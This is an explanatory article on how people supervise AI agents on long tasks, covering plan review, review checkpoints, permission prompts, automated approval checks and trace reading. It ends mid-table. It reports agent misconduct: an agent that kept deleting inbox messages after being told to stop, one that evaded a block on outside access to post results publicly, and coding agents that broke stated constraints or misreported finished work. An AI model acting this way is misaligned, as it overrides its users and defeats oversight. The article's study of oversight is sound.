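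A fault of this kind can even make the result look better. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to develop a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so participants needed a stand-in for this. By default, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it used for the predictions, which produced high but meaningless accuracy. Of the 15 notebooks that presented a trained model, 11 had this fault. A plan to "create a stand-in, train the model and report its accuracy" would have looked fine because it leaves out which variables go into the stand-in.

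### When edits help and when they do harm

He and colleagues divided their participants into four groups, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent during the run. Three of the six original plans had faults. The table compares the two groups that could not correct the agent during the run.

| Task | Original plan | Average rating, no editing | Average rating, editing allowed | Success, no editing | Success, editing allowed |
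| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | Good | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Good | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing improved only the currency plan. That plan put the user's two exchanges in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Splitting the step fixed this, though not everyone noticed the fault. Across all four groups, editing significantly lowered the ratings of four of the other plans, but it significantly reduced success only for the alarm plan.

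He and colleagues think part of the difficulty was that people couldn't see how the agent would turn a step into an action. A step that looked redundant may have held a detail the agent needed, and deleting a step was the most common edit made with the buttons provided (394 of 703 uses). Participants also had little to add, because the tasks were invented and the agent had the same task description they did.

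In Magentic-UI's main test, a simulated user helped the agents more when it had information about the task than when it ran on a stronger model. The agents ran on GPT-4o and worked on 162 questions from GAIA, a collection of tasks for AI assistants. On their own, they answered 30.3% correctly. They answered 42.6% correctly with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that ran on GPT-4o but had notes on each question, including a person's plan for solving it.

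We can't attribute all of that gain to planning, because the simulated user could also help later. The user with notes answered a request for help in 10% of tasks and supplied the final answer itself in 18%. Those tasks could, in principle, account for the whole improvement of 21.6 percentage points.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza. These users often edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences. Many found that the agent followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it ignored some of their changes.

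Edits may help mainly when they add something the agent lacks, which would reconcile these results. A supervisor who can name the fact, preference or rule behind an edit has a good reason to make it. Rewriting a step only to make it clearer is riskier, and asking the agent what the step is for may be better.

### When a plausible plan lowers the reviewer's guard

Being able to edit plans did not make people better at judging them. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as right if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. All four groups averaged 50% or 51% right, about what they would have scored by trusting every plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each good one.

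The measure is a little harsh on people who trusted the credit card plan, which counted as flawed even though the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time without help. But most people also trusted the currency plan, which never worked without edits. Editing made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and left participants less confident in the plan.

He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure misled people. They didn't compare these people with a group that saw no plan, so the study can't show that reading a plan makes someone less critical of the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea. People in that study who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent's process was reasonable.

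Asking reviewers to identify the assumptions behind an AI's plan seems to reduce overreliance on the AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions question reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a supervisor's impression may be a poor guide to which question works. The AI had already written the draft in this experiment, but it seems reasonable to ask about assumptions before work starts, when the answer can still change the work.

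### Changing the plan after the first results

Some choices only become clear once the work has begun. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for researchers in which the plan can change as results come in. The agent proposes a plan inside the researcher's own document. The researcher can edit each step, assign it to the agent or themselves, run the steps one at a time, and correct each step's output before the next step uses it. If a major edit makes the later steps obsolete, the agent replaces them.

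In a lab study, 16 researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent to work on questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in their Cocoa plans, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, but rated the two equally useful and not significantly different in ease of use. More control therefore didn't lead to noticeably better results, at least in sessions with about 25 minutes on each system. The chat window lacked both editable plans and step-by-step execution, so the study can't show which of these made Cocoa easier to steer.

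Several participants ran one step at a time to keep early mistakes from spreading. Two of them checked and corrected the agent's list of papers before letting it continue. When seven of the researchers used Cocoa for a week, they kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, including strategic decisions and close reading.

Running every step this way would keep a supervisor at the desk throughout a three-hour task, so it makes more sense to do it only for the one or two steps that the rest depend on.

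### How much detail to ask for

A detailed plan exposes more of the agent's choices, but it takes longer to read and can look more carefully considered than it is. Five of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study complained that plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. Cocoa's users wanted a full plan for predictable work such as a literature review, but for brainstorming, some preferred to decide on each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

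In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs by a coding agent, using four models and eight variations of the plan. The agent solved more problems with a standard plan, but performed worse with a poor plan than with none. It also strayed from its plans, and periodic reminders reduced this and improved its success rate.

None of these studies tested how plan length affects a supervisor's ability to find faults. For a task like the briefing, a reasonable compromise is one line per step, with the step's result and any choice that would change the conclusions, such as which measure to use. The agent can leave out routine actions such as opening files.

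The supervisor should also see the whole plan before settling any part of it. In a demonstration by Zhuang and colleagues, Claude Code's text interface prompted the user to choose a software framework without showing the later steps. Their browser tool showed every step, and the user added requirements to two later steps, which the agent then carried out.

### Five checks, in order

1. **Compare the plan with the purpose.** Find the step that produces each thing the brief asks for, and consider whether its result would help the reader make their decision. This comes first because there is no point in refining a plan for the wrong task.
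2. **Find the assumptions.** Ask the agent what has to be true for each step to work, then look for anything it has missed.
3. **Find the step on which most others depend.** Note which earlier results each step uses. The step whose results are used most deserves the closest reading now and the first look once work begins.
4. **Remove unrequested work.** Every step should serve some part of the brief. Before deleting one, check that no later step needs its result.
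5. **Mark the steps that cannot be undone.** Magentic-UI sorts actions into those that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, those that may be, such as clicking a button, and those that never are, such as scrolling. The same three groups work for the steps of a plan.

After the review, the agent should save the accepted plan in a file and reread it before each step. The file keeps the plan available if compaction drops it from the context, and rereading it is the kind of reminder that helped in Hirzel and Jabbarvand's runs.

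### A seven-step plan with two faults

In the invented example, the agent reads the brief and proposes this plan:

1. Read one country's documents at a time and record each fact in the table with its supporting sentence.
2. Search all 24 documents for facts still missing from the table.
3. Send the table with the two questions and wait for answers.
4. Rank the countries by the legal time limit for permits and give the fastest ones the most space.
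5. Write a section on each country that answers the four questions in the brief.
6. Compare permit times and border delays across the countries.
7. Check the length and document numbers, then send the analyst the draft and the list of assumptions.

The analyst compares the plan with the purpose and finds a fault in step 4. The board needs to know how long permits really take, but the step ranks countries by the time they promise, so a country that promises 30 days but takes 75 would rank above one that promises 60 and takes 50. The step also gives countries unequal space, which nobody asked for. The analyst changes it to "Order the countries by observed permit time, where there is one, and give each the same space." If the analyst noticed the fault only after step 5, the agent would have to rewrite most of the country sections.

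After the other checks, the analyst leaves the remaining six steps as they are. When asked for its assumptions, the agent says it expects the documents to answer all four questions for every country, and the brief already covers what to do if they don't. Steps 2 to 6 all depend on the table from step 1, so the analyst plans to look at that first. No step is irreversible, because the agent writes only to new files and sends the draft to the analyst, not the client.

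The second fault appears only when the agent reads the documents. One country's survey gives an average wait of 60 days, counted from the day of application. Another's gives 50 days, but counts from when the permit office accepts the application as complete, three weeks after it is submitted. The agent copies both figures correctly, so checking each row of the table separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The firm's permit method has no rule for when the count should begin. In step 6, the agent would therefore report that the second country is ten days faster, when it is about 11 days slower.

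During the plan review, the analyst could have asked whether every survey counts permit days the same way, but the agent couldn't have answered before reading the surveys. The analyst has the best chance of catching the fault at step 3, when the table arrives. The analyst can then compare when the count starts in each permit row, and add that check to the permit method for the next briefing.

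## Deciding where the agent must stop for review

Some mistakes, such as the mismatched permit counts in the invented briefing, appear only after work has begun. To catch them, the supervisor has to check the work itself, which they can do in three broad ways. They can approve every action, such as running a command, through a separate permission prompt. They can let the agent work freely between a few review checkpoints. Or they can watch it work without planned stops and interrupt if something looks wrong.

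All three have weaknesses. Someone who approves actions one at a time can miss the larger problem, because a hundred harmless commands can still produce the wrong briefing. Watching works only while the supervisor pays attention, and the agent may send an email before they can react. Watching also takes time. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent's reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

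Some products combine the three. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. It works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user actively supervises, and it declines some high-risk tasks.

### How supervision changes with experience

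Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on what users choose. It covers Claude Code sessions, where users can approve actions one by one or let them all run automatically, and about a million tool calls made through the company's API, which other firms use to build products on its models.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

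That reading is plausible, but other explanations fit too. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic also notes that the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each action, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks. More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision, since the study didn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

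Most of this evidence comes from short stretches of work, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in late September, or 45 minutes in early January. A person can easily watch a 45-second turn, but probably not a three-hour one.

Anthropic then had Claude group 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason the work stopped. These were the most common reasons:

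| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
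| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was a request for approval. Its questions are useful, but they can't replace review checkpoints, because it asks only about problems it has noticed.

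The API data gives some idea of how many actions need approval. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run with 200 tool calls would contain one or two irreversible actions. If software could reliably pick those out, the supervisor could review only those and skip more than 99% of the approval prompts.

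Claude produced all of these labels. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, but they checked some labels against the company's own use. In those checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. It also couldn't always tell a real action from a test. The sample counts tool calls instead of tasks, which gives extra weight to long programming jobs with many file edits. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would take far more irreversible actions than the average suggests.

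### What people catch when they approve everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve actions by reflex. The approval rate doesn't prove this on its own, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because it is a convenient way to ask for a change.

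A controlled test gives better evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

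Testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands (937), including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers had rejected. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

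Habituation would produce that decline, and people often call habituation to permission prompts approval fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been working faster or less carefully all along.

#### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it sells Claude Code and announced the results along with its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, because a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. They caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is probably too low an estimate for a developer protecting a live database. But even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many, they would catch only about 41%.

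The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had safer habits or tasks. Both figures cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

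The automated check had more trouble with real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says an earlier version examined the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so that these couldn't sway it towards approving an action. This version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases in the second group, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

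In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. A supervisor can reduce this risk by naming the drastic actions they allow. The company advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems carefully themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

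The test supports only the conclusion that people who approve a long series of commands miss most of the clearly dangerous ones. It didn't measure how well people review work at a few chosen points. An automated check for dangerous commands doesn't help with errors of content either. It might stop the agent from uploading a client's files, but it wouldn't flag a wrong permit time.

#### What the prompt shows

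The approval prompts are partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically by showing the command instead of what it would do to the files. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. People who report a problem aren't a random sample of users, so these counts don't show how common either failure is.

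In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants had been reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three kinds of approval among 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. One group approved every action. Another saw only the ten that a model had picked out for review, including all of those seven. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

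| | Approve every action | Model picks what to ask about | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules did worst, although only its difference from the first group remained significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They still felt as much in control as the other groups did.

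People sometimes want an action they didn't request. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, for instance, and many may have been glad of it. The groups also weren't fully random, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the rule-writing group. The experiment still gives a good reason not to add "ask me first" to every rule. If the supervisor already knows that the agent should never delete a file, it is better to say so.

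Participants in Yan's study who had to approve every action did far better than Anthropic's testers. They saw plain descriptions of each action, including any amount, recipient or data involved, and had only 18 decisions to make and no other work to do. The actions also differed between the two groups, so we can't tell how much the descriptions or the lighter workload helped. But it takes little effort to include in an approval prompt what will change, who will see it and whether anyone can undo it.

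### Which points deserve a stop

A supervisor who doesn't approve everything has to choose where to look. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. An opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, lists the effect on customers, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Neither list mentions how much later work depends on a result, which matters most in a long run. Together these suggest four questions:

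1. Can anyone undo the action?
2. What would a mistake cost?
3. How likely is a mistake here?
4. How much later work will use the result?

An agent should stop for review before an irreversible action with serious consequences, even if a mistake is unlikely. For reversible work, the decision depends on the combination of how likely a mistake is, how hard it would be to fix, and how much later work relies on the result. An agent may often choose a poor heading, but fixing it takes a few seconds and nothing depends on it. A table of permit times may contain mistakes less often, but it needs review more because every later section will repeat them.

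The questions also help decide when the agent should stop. It has to stop before an irreversible action, because asking afterwards is what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control". For work that other steps depend on, the best time is just after the agent has produced the result and before it uses it, because the reviewer then has something to check and there is less to redo than there would be later.

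Sometimes the supervisor can remove the need for a stop. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* suggests having the agent prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin. An agent that saves 30 emails as drafts needs one review before sending, instead of 30 approvals. A writing agent can likewise save each version under a new name instead of overwriting the old one.

Unnecessary stops can be expensive. The Business Times cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running one bank's customer-service agent. The share will differ in other work, but a supervisor should be able to say what risk each stop is meant to reduce.

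### A requested stop and an enforced one

A supervisor can ask for a stop in the brief, as the invented analyst did with "wait for my answer". Software can also enforce a stop by blocking an action until a person approves it. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that in coding agents, the harness enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions.

A requested stop fails if the agent forgets the instruction, misreads it or prioritizes another. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to post its results only to Slack but spent an hour finding a way around the software's block on outside access, then posted them publicly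 on GitHub.

So even an enforced limit can fail if it has a gap and the agent keeps looking for one. Withholding access the agent doesn't need is safest. An agent with no email password can't send an email, even if it tries. Willison, an independent software developer, takes this view in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agrees that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without the data or tools that could do harm.

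Limiting an agent's access can also reduce the number of approval prompts. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can reach only certain files and websites. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting actions inside a sandbox run without approval cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This works only if the sandbox's boundaries are correct.

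Software can recognise an upload or a deletion but can't easily recognise a doubtful figure, so one solution is to tie a check of the content to an action that the software can recognise. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a system in which a written specification sets out where a stop is mandatory, where the agent may request one and where none is needed. In the paper's example, the software pauses the run whenever an agent tries to write a note, and nothing the agent writes can lift the pause. The prototype approved every request automatically during its tests, so the tests show that software can impose the stop but not that a person would use it well.

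Some products offer less control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to repeated permission prompts was often a model that reviewed the agent's actions, and users had little or no influence over that model.

### When a check is worth its cost

The two rules below are original arithmetic with invented inputs, not findings from a study. The first shows whether a check saves more time than it takes:

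p × d × saving > cost

Here p is the chance that the work contains a serious error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and the saving is the time gained by catching it now instead of at the end. Suppose an agent stops for review after one hour of a three-hour run, and the work has a 20% chance of containing an error that would ruin the remaining two hours. Then p = 0.2 and the saving is 120 minutes. The check takes 6 minutes.

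- If the reviewer catches half of such errors, the check saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 120 = 12 minutes on average, twice what it costs.
- If the reviewer catches 13.6%, it saves only 0.2 × 0.136 × 120 = 3.3 minutes and isn't worth doing.

The check breaks even at d = 0.25. The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's testers approving commands, so it represents a reviewer who clicks through a checkpoint the way those testers clicked through prompts.

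A careless check also provides little reassurance. If work has a 20% chance of containing an error, passing a reviewer who catches half of all errors and never rejects good work lowers that chance to about 11%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the chance is still almost 18%.

By the same rule, approving every action rarely makes sense. People in Yan's study who did so spent about eight seconds on each prompt. If they caught 13.6% of harmful actions, a prompt would be worthwhile only when the expected harm from an action would take more than 59 seconds to repair (8 ÷ 0.136). If one action in a thousand is harmful, a harmful action would have to take more than 16 hours to repair. Deleting a customer database easily meets that standard, but opening a file doesn't.

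### How often to check

The second rule gives the best interval between checks. Suppose every check takes c hours, errors occur at a steady rate of λ per hour, and the reviewer catches each error at the next check. Suppose also that an hour of lost agent work counts as much as an hour of review. With a check every T hours, reviewing costs c ÷ T hours for each hour the agent works. An error occurs on average halfway between two checks, so it spoils T ÷ 2 hours of work. The total cost per hour is

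c ÷ T + λT ÷ 2

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, at

T = √(2c ÷ λ)

If a check takes 0.1 hours (6 minutes) and the agent makes 0.2 errors an hour (one every five hours), the best interval between checks is √(2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 1 hour. The total time lost is then 12 minutes per hour of work. Checking twice as often or half as often raises it only to 15 minutes, so a rough estimate of the interval is good enough.

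The form of this rule comes from J. W. Young, who in 1974 worked out how often a computer should save its state so that a crash wouldn't destroy too much work. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation. In one of its examples, a system that fails once an hour and needs 30 seconds to save should save about every 7.7 minutes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) describes the same balance between the overhead of checkpoints and the expected loss from errors.

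This calculation assumes that an hour of the agent's work is worth as much as an hour of the supervisor's time. If it is worth only 15 minutes of the supervisor's time, the best interval doubles to two hours. The time counted for each check should also include the agent's wait for the supervisor to return, which may be much longer than the review itself.

The rule also holds only if the supervisor can keep whatever the agent did before the error. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider the case where the agent has to redo everything since the last check. An error then wastes a full interval of work instead of half of one, so the 2 disappears from Young's formula. In the example, the best interval falls from an hour to about 40 minutes.

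Zhao and colleagues tested their version with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations, each using the result of the one before. When a check used as many resources as one, four or 16 calls to the model, the best intervals were four, eight and 16 steps, as the formula had predicted. So a check that uses 16 times the resources needs to happen only a quarter as often. But a program did the checking and always recognised a wrong result, which no human reviewer can guarantee. The model's error rate also varied sharply from one step to another. If errors tend to occur early, as Wang and colleagues found in failed runs, the first checks should be closer together than the later ones.

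#### When the reviewer misses things

If the reviewer has only a probability d of catching an error at each check, the error survives for longer. It lasts an average of T × (1 ÷ d − 1 ÷ 2) hours instead of T ÷ 2, provided that each check offers a fresh chance of finding it. The best interval becomes

T = √(c ÷ (λ × (1 ÷ d − 1 ÷ 2)))

At d = 0.5, that gives a check about every 35 minutes instead of every hour. At d = 0.136, it gives one every 16 minutes, which is far too often for a three-hour run. Without checks, the agent would make 0.6 errors on average, and finding each at the end would lose about 90 minutes, for an average loss of 54 minutes. Eleven checks would take 66 minutes, which is more than they could save even if they prevented all of that loss, so a reviewer this inattentive should improve the checks rather than add more.

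Checks also aren't really independent. Someone who has misunderstood a table once will probably misunderstand it again, so a second check by the same person adds less than the formula implies. A different person, or a different question about the same work, is more likely to expose the error. Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one saved state, which makes sense here too, because an error missed at one check is also in the copy saved then.

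Habituation makes frequent checks even less attractive. In the example with d = 0.5, checking every 35 minutes instead of every hour lowers the total time lost from 24 to 21 minutes per hour of work. But if the extra checks lower the reviewer's catch rate to 25%, the time lost rises to 35 minutes. Nobody has measured how fast attention falls at review checkpoints, where each stop shows something different. It may well fall more slowly than at permission prompts, but *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar decline among people who review agents' code. The supervisor should therefore start with fewer stops than the formula gives and make sure each one shows the reviewer something worth reading.

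### The stops for the invented briefing

The analyst sets the first stop after about an hour, when the agent should have finished its table of claims, because every later section depends on that table. Checking ten random rows, every permit and border row, and the date from which each survey counts will take about 20 minutes. If there is a 20% chance of a serious error that would waste two hours of the agent's work, and the analyst catches 80% of such errors, the check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 120 = 19 minutes, slightly less than it takes. The analyst keeps the stop anyway because the calculation covers only the agent's time. If an undetected error led the board to choose the wrong country, the client would lose far more than two hours.

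The analyst has the agent make its second stop after the first country section instead of after all of them, because a fault in the first, such as opening with the legal limit instead of the observed wait, would probably recur in the others. This stop comes about 80 minutes into the run, when 100 minutes of work can still be saved. With p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, a six-minute check saves ten minutes on average.

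A third stop 50 minutes before the end would be harder to justify because, even with the same chance of an error, it would take six minutes and save only five on average.

| Point in the run | What happens | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening documents, editing the table | No stop | The agent has access only to its own folder and the 24 documents |
| Before the first draft file | The analyst reviews the table and answers the two questions | Software blocks new files in the draft folder until the analyst approves |
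| After the first country section | The analyst reads that section | The brief asks the agent to stop |
| Uploading or emailing anything | Never allowed | Software blocks it, and the agent has no email password |

The request to open the draft folder would normally read "Create file: draft_01". The analyst changes it to "Start writing from the table? Check when each survey starts counting permit days." If the agent ignores the later request to stop after one section, the analyst will notice when a second section appears in the folder. Nothing irreversible will have happened by then.

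## Reading the agent's work while it is under way

At a review checkpoint, the supervisor has a few minutes to check work that may have taken the agent an hour. That isn't enough time to redo the work, so the supervisor needs to know which problems are likely and where they would show up.

### What people object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 software sessions that developers had shared publicly from 1,639 projects. The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session and pick out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be real failures.

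The model then sorted the episodes into seven kinds. Nearly a third fitted more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column gives a question for each kind that also works for writing and research.

| What went wrong | Share | Example | Question for the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broke a stated constraint | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | Does the work respect every limit in the brief? |
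| Misread the developer's intent | 27% | Built endless scrolling when asked for separate pages | What does the agent seem to think I asked for? |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Declared a feature complete just before it failed | What shows that this step is done? |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Added a test that expected the wrong year | Is the content correct when I compare it with the source? |
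| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Said the files named in an error message didn't exist | What did the agent conclude before it had read enough? |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape | What is here that I didn't request? |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% | Used a command format the system didn't accept | Which searches or tools failed, and what did the agent do then? |

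The model's labels for the kind of failure matched the researchers' agreed labels in 84 of 100 sampled episodes. A more serious limit is that the study counts a failure only if the developer noticed it and said so in the chat. The log contains no objection if the developer quietly fixed the code or never saw the mistake. The shares therefore describe complaints, and probably understate faulty code, which is easy to fix without comment. Even more mistakes would go unmentioned in a briefing, because a wrong figure doesn't make anything crash.

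Broken constraints and misreports still deserve early attention. Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per developer message fell, but these two kinds made up a growing share of them. Broken constraints accounted for 49% of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, and 32% in code editors. The two settings differed in their agents and tasks, so we can't conclude that delegating more work causes more violations.

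A reviewer can also start by checking for whatever went wrong in the last session, because every kind of failure tended to recur in the next session on the same project. Waiting for the agent to notice is a poor alternative, since in the few episodes with a logged repair, 91% of the repairs came only after the developer objected.

### Small errors in a long trace

Errors in an agent's work aren't easy to find, even for a reader who knows what to look for. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft ran three studies of how well people find them, each with 12 participants who had used agents before.

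In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often (six times), the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

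The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the agent's text, screenshots or plans were wordy or repetitive. One said it was hard to go back to something he hadn't checked immediately.

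A better layout makes it quicker to find information about an agent's run. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows an agent's activity, files, timing and commands in separate views. Eight people each answered questions about two recorded runs of 19 to 40 minutes, using AgentGUI for one and the agent's standard dashboard for the other. They averaged 90 seconds per question in AgentGUI and 145 in the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of the questions correctly in AgentGUI and 80% in the dashboard, although one person's score of 50% in the dashboard accounts for part of that difference. They also found AgentGUI less demanding and less frustrating.

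Participants knew from the questions what to look for and learned from the quiz where to find it. A supervisor at a checkpoint doesn't get this help. The people with the aquarium task might have found the problem quickly if someone had asked them where the youth price came from. AgentGUI's result is good evidence for a clear layout, but it doesn't show that such a layout helps people notice more problems on their own.

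### Shorter displays and false confidence

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the long trace with three shorter displays, all made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a paragraph with links to screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. Participants could still open the full trace.

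When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the list. Each display had its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. People took longest with the list, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for each of the others.

A flowchart can show sensible steps, such as finding the aquarium's prices and multiplying them by the number of visits, without showing that the agent made up one of the prices. This may be why people defended wrong answers by calling the process reasonable. Several participants wanted to know what the agent had failed to find and why, and one ranked the list highest because it was the only display that showed this.

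In the third study, the researchers attached the list to the full trace. Every requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
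| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
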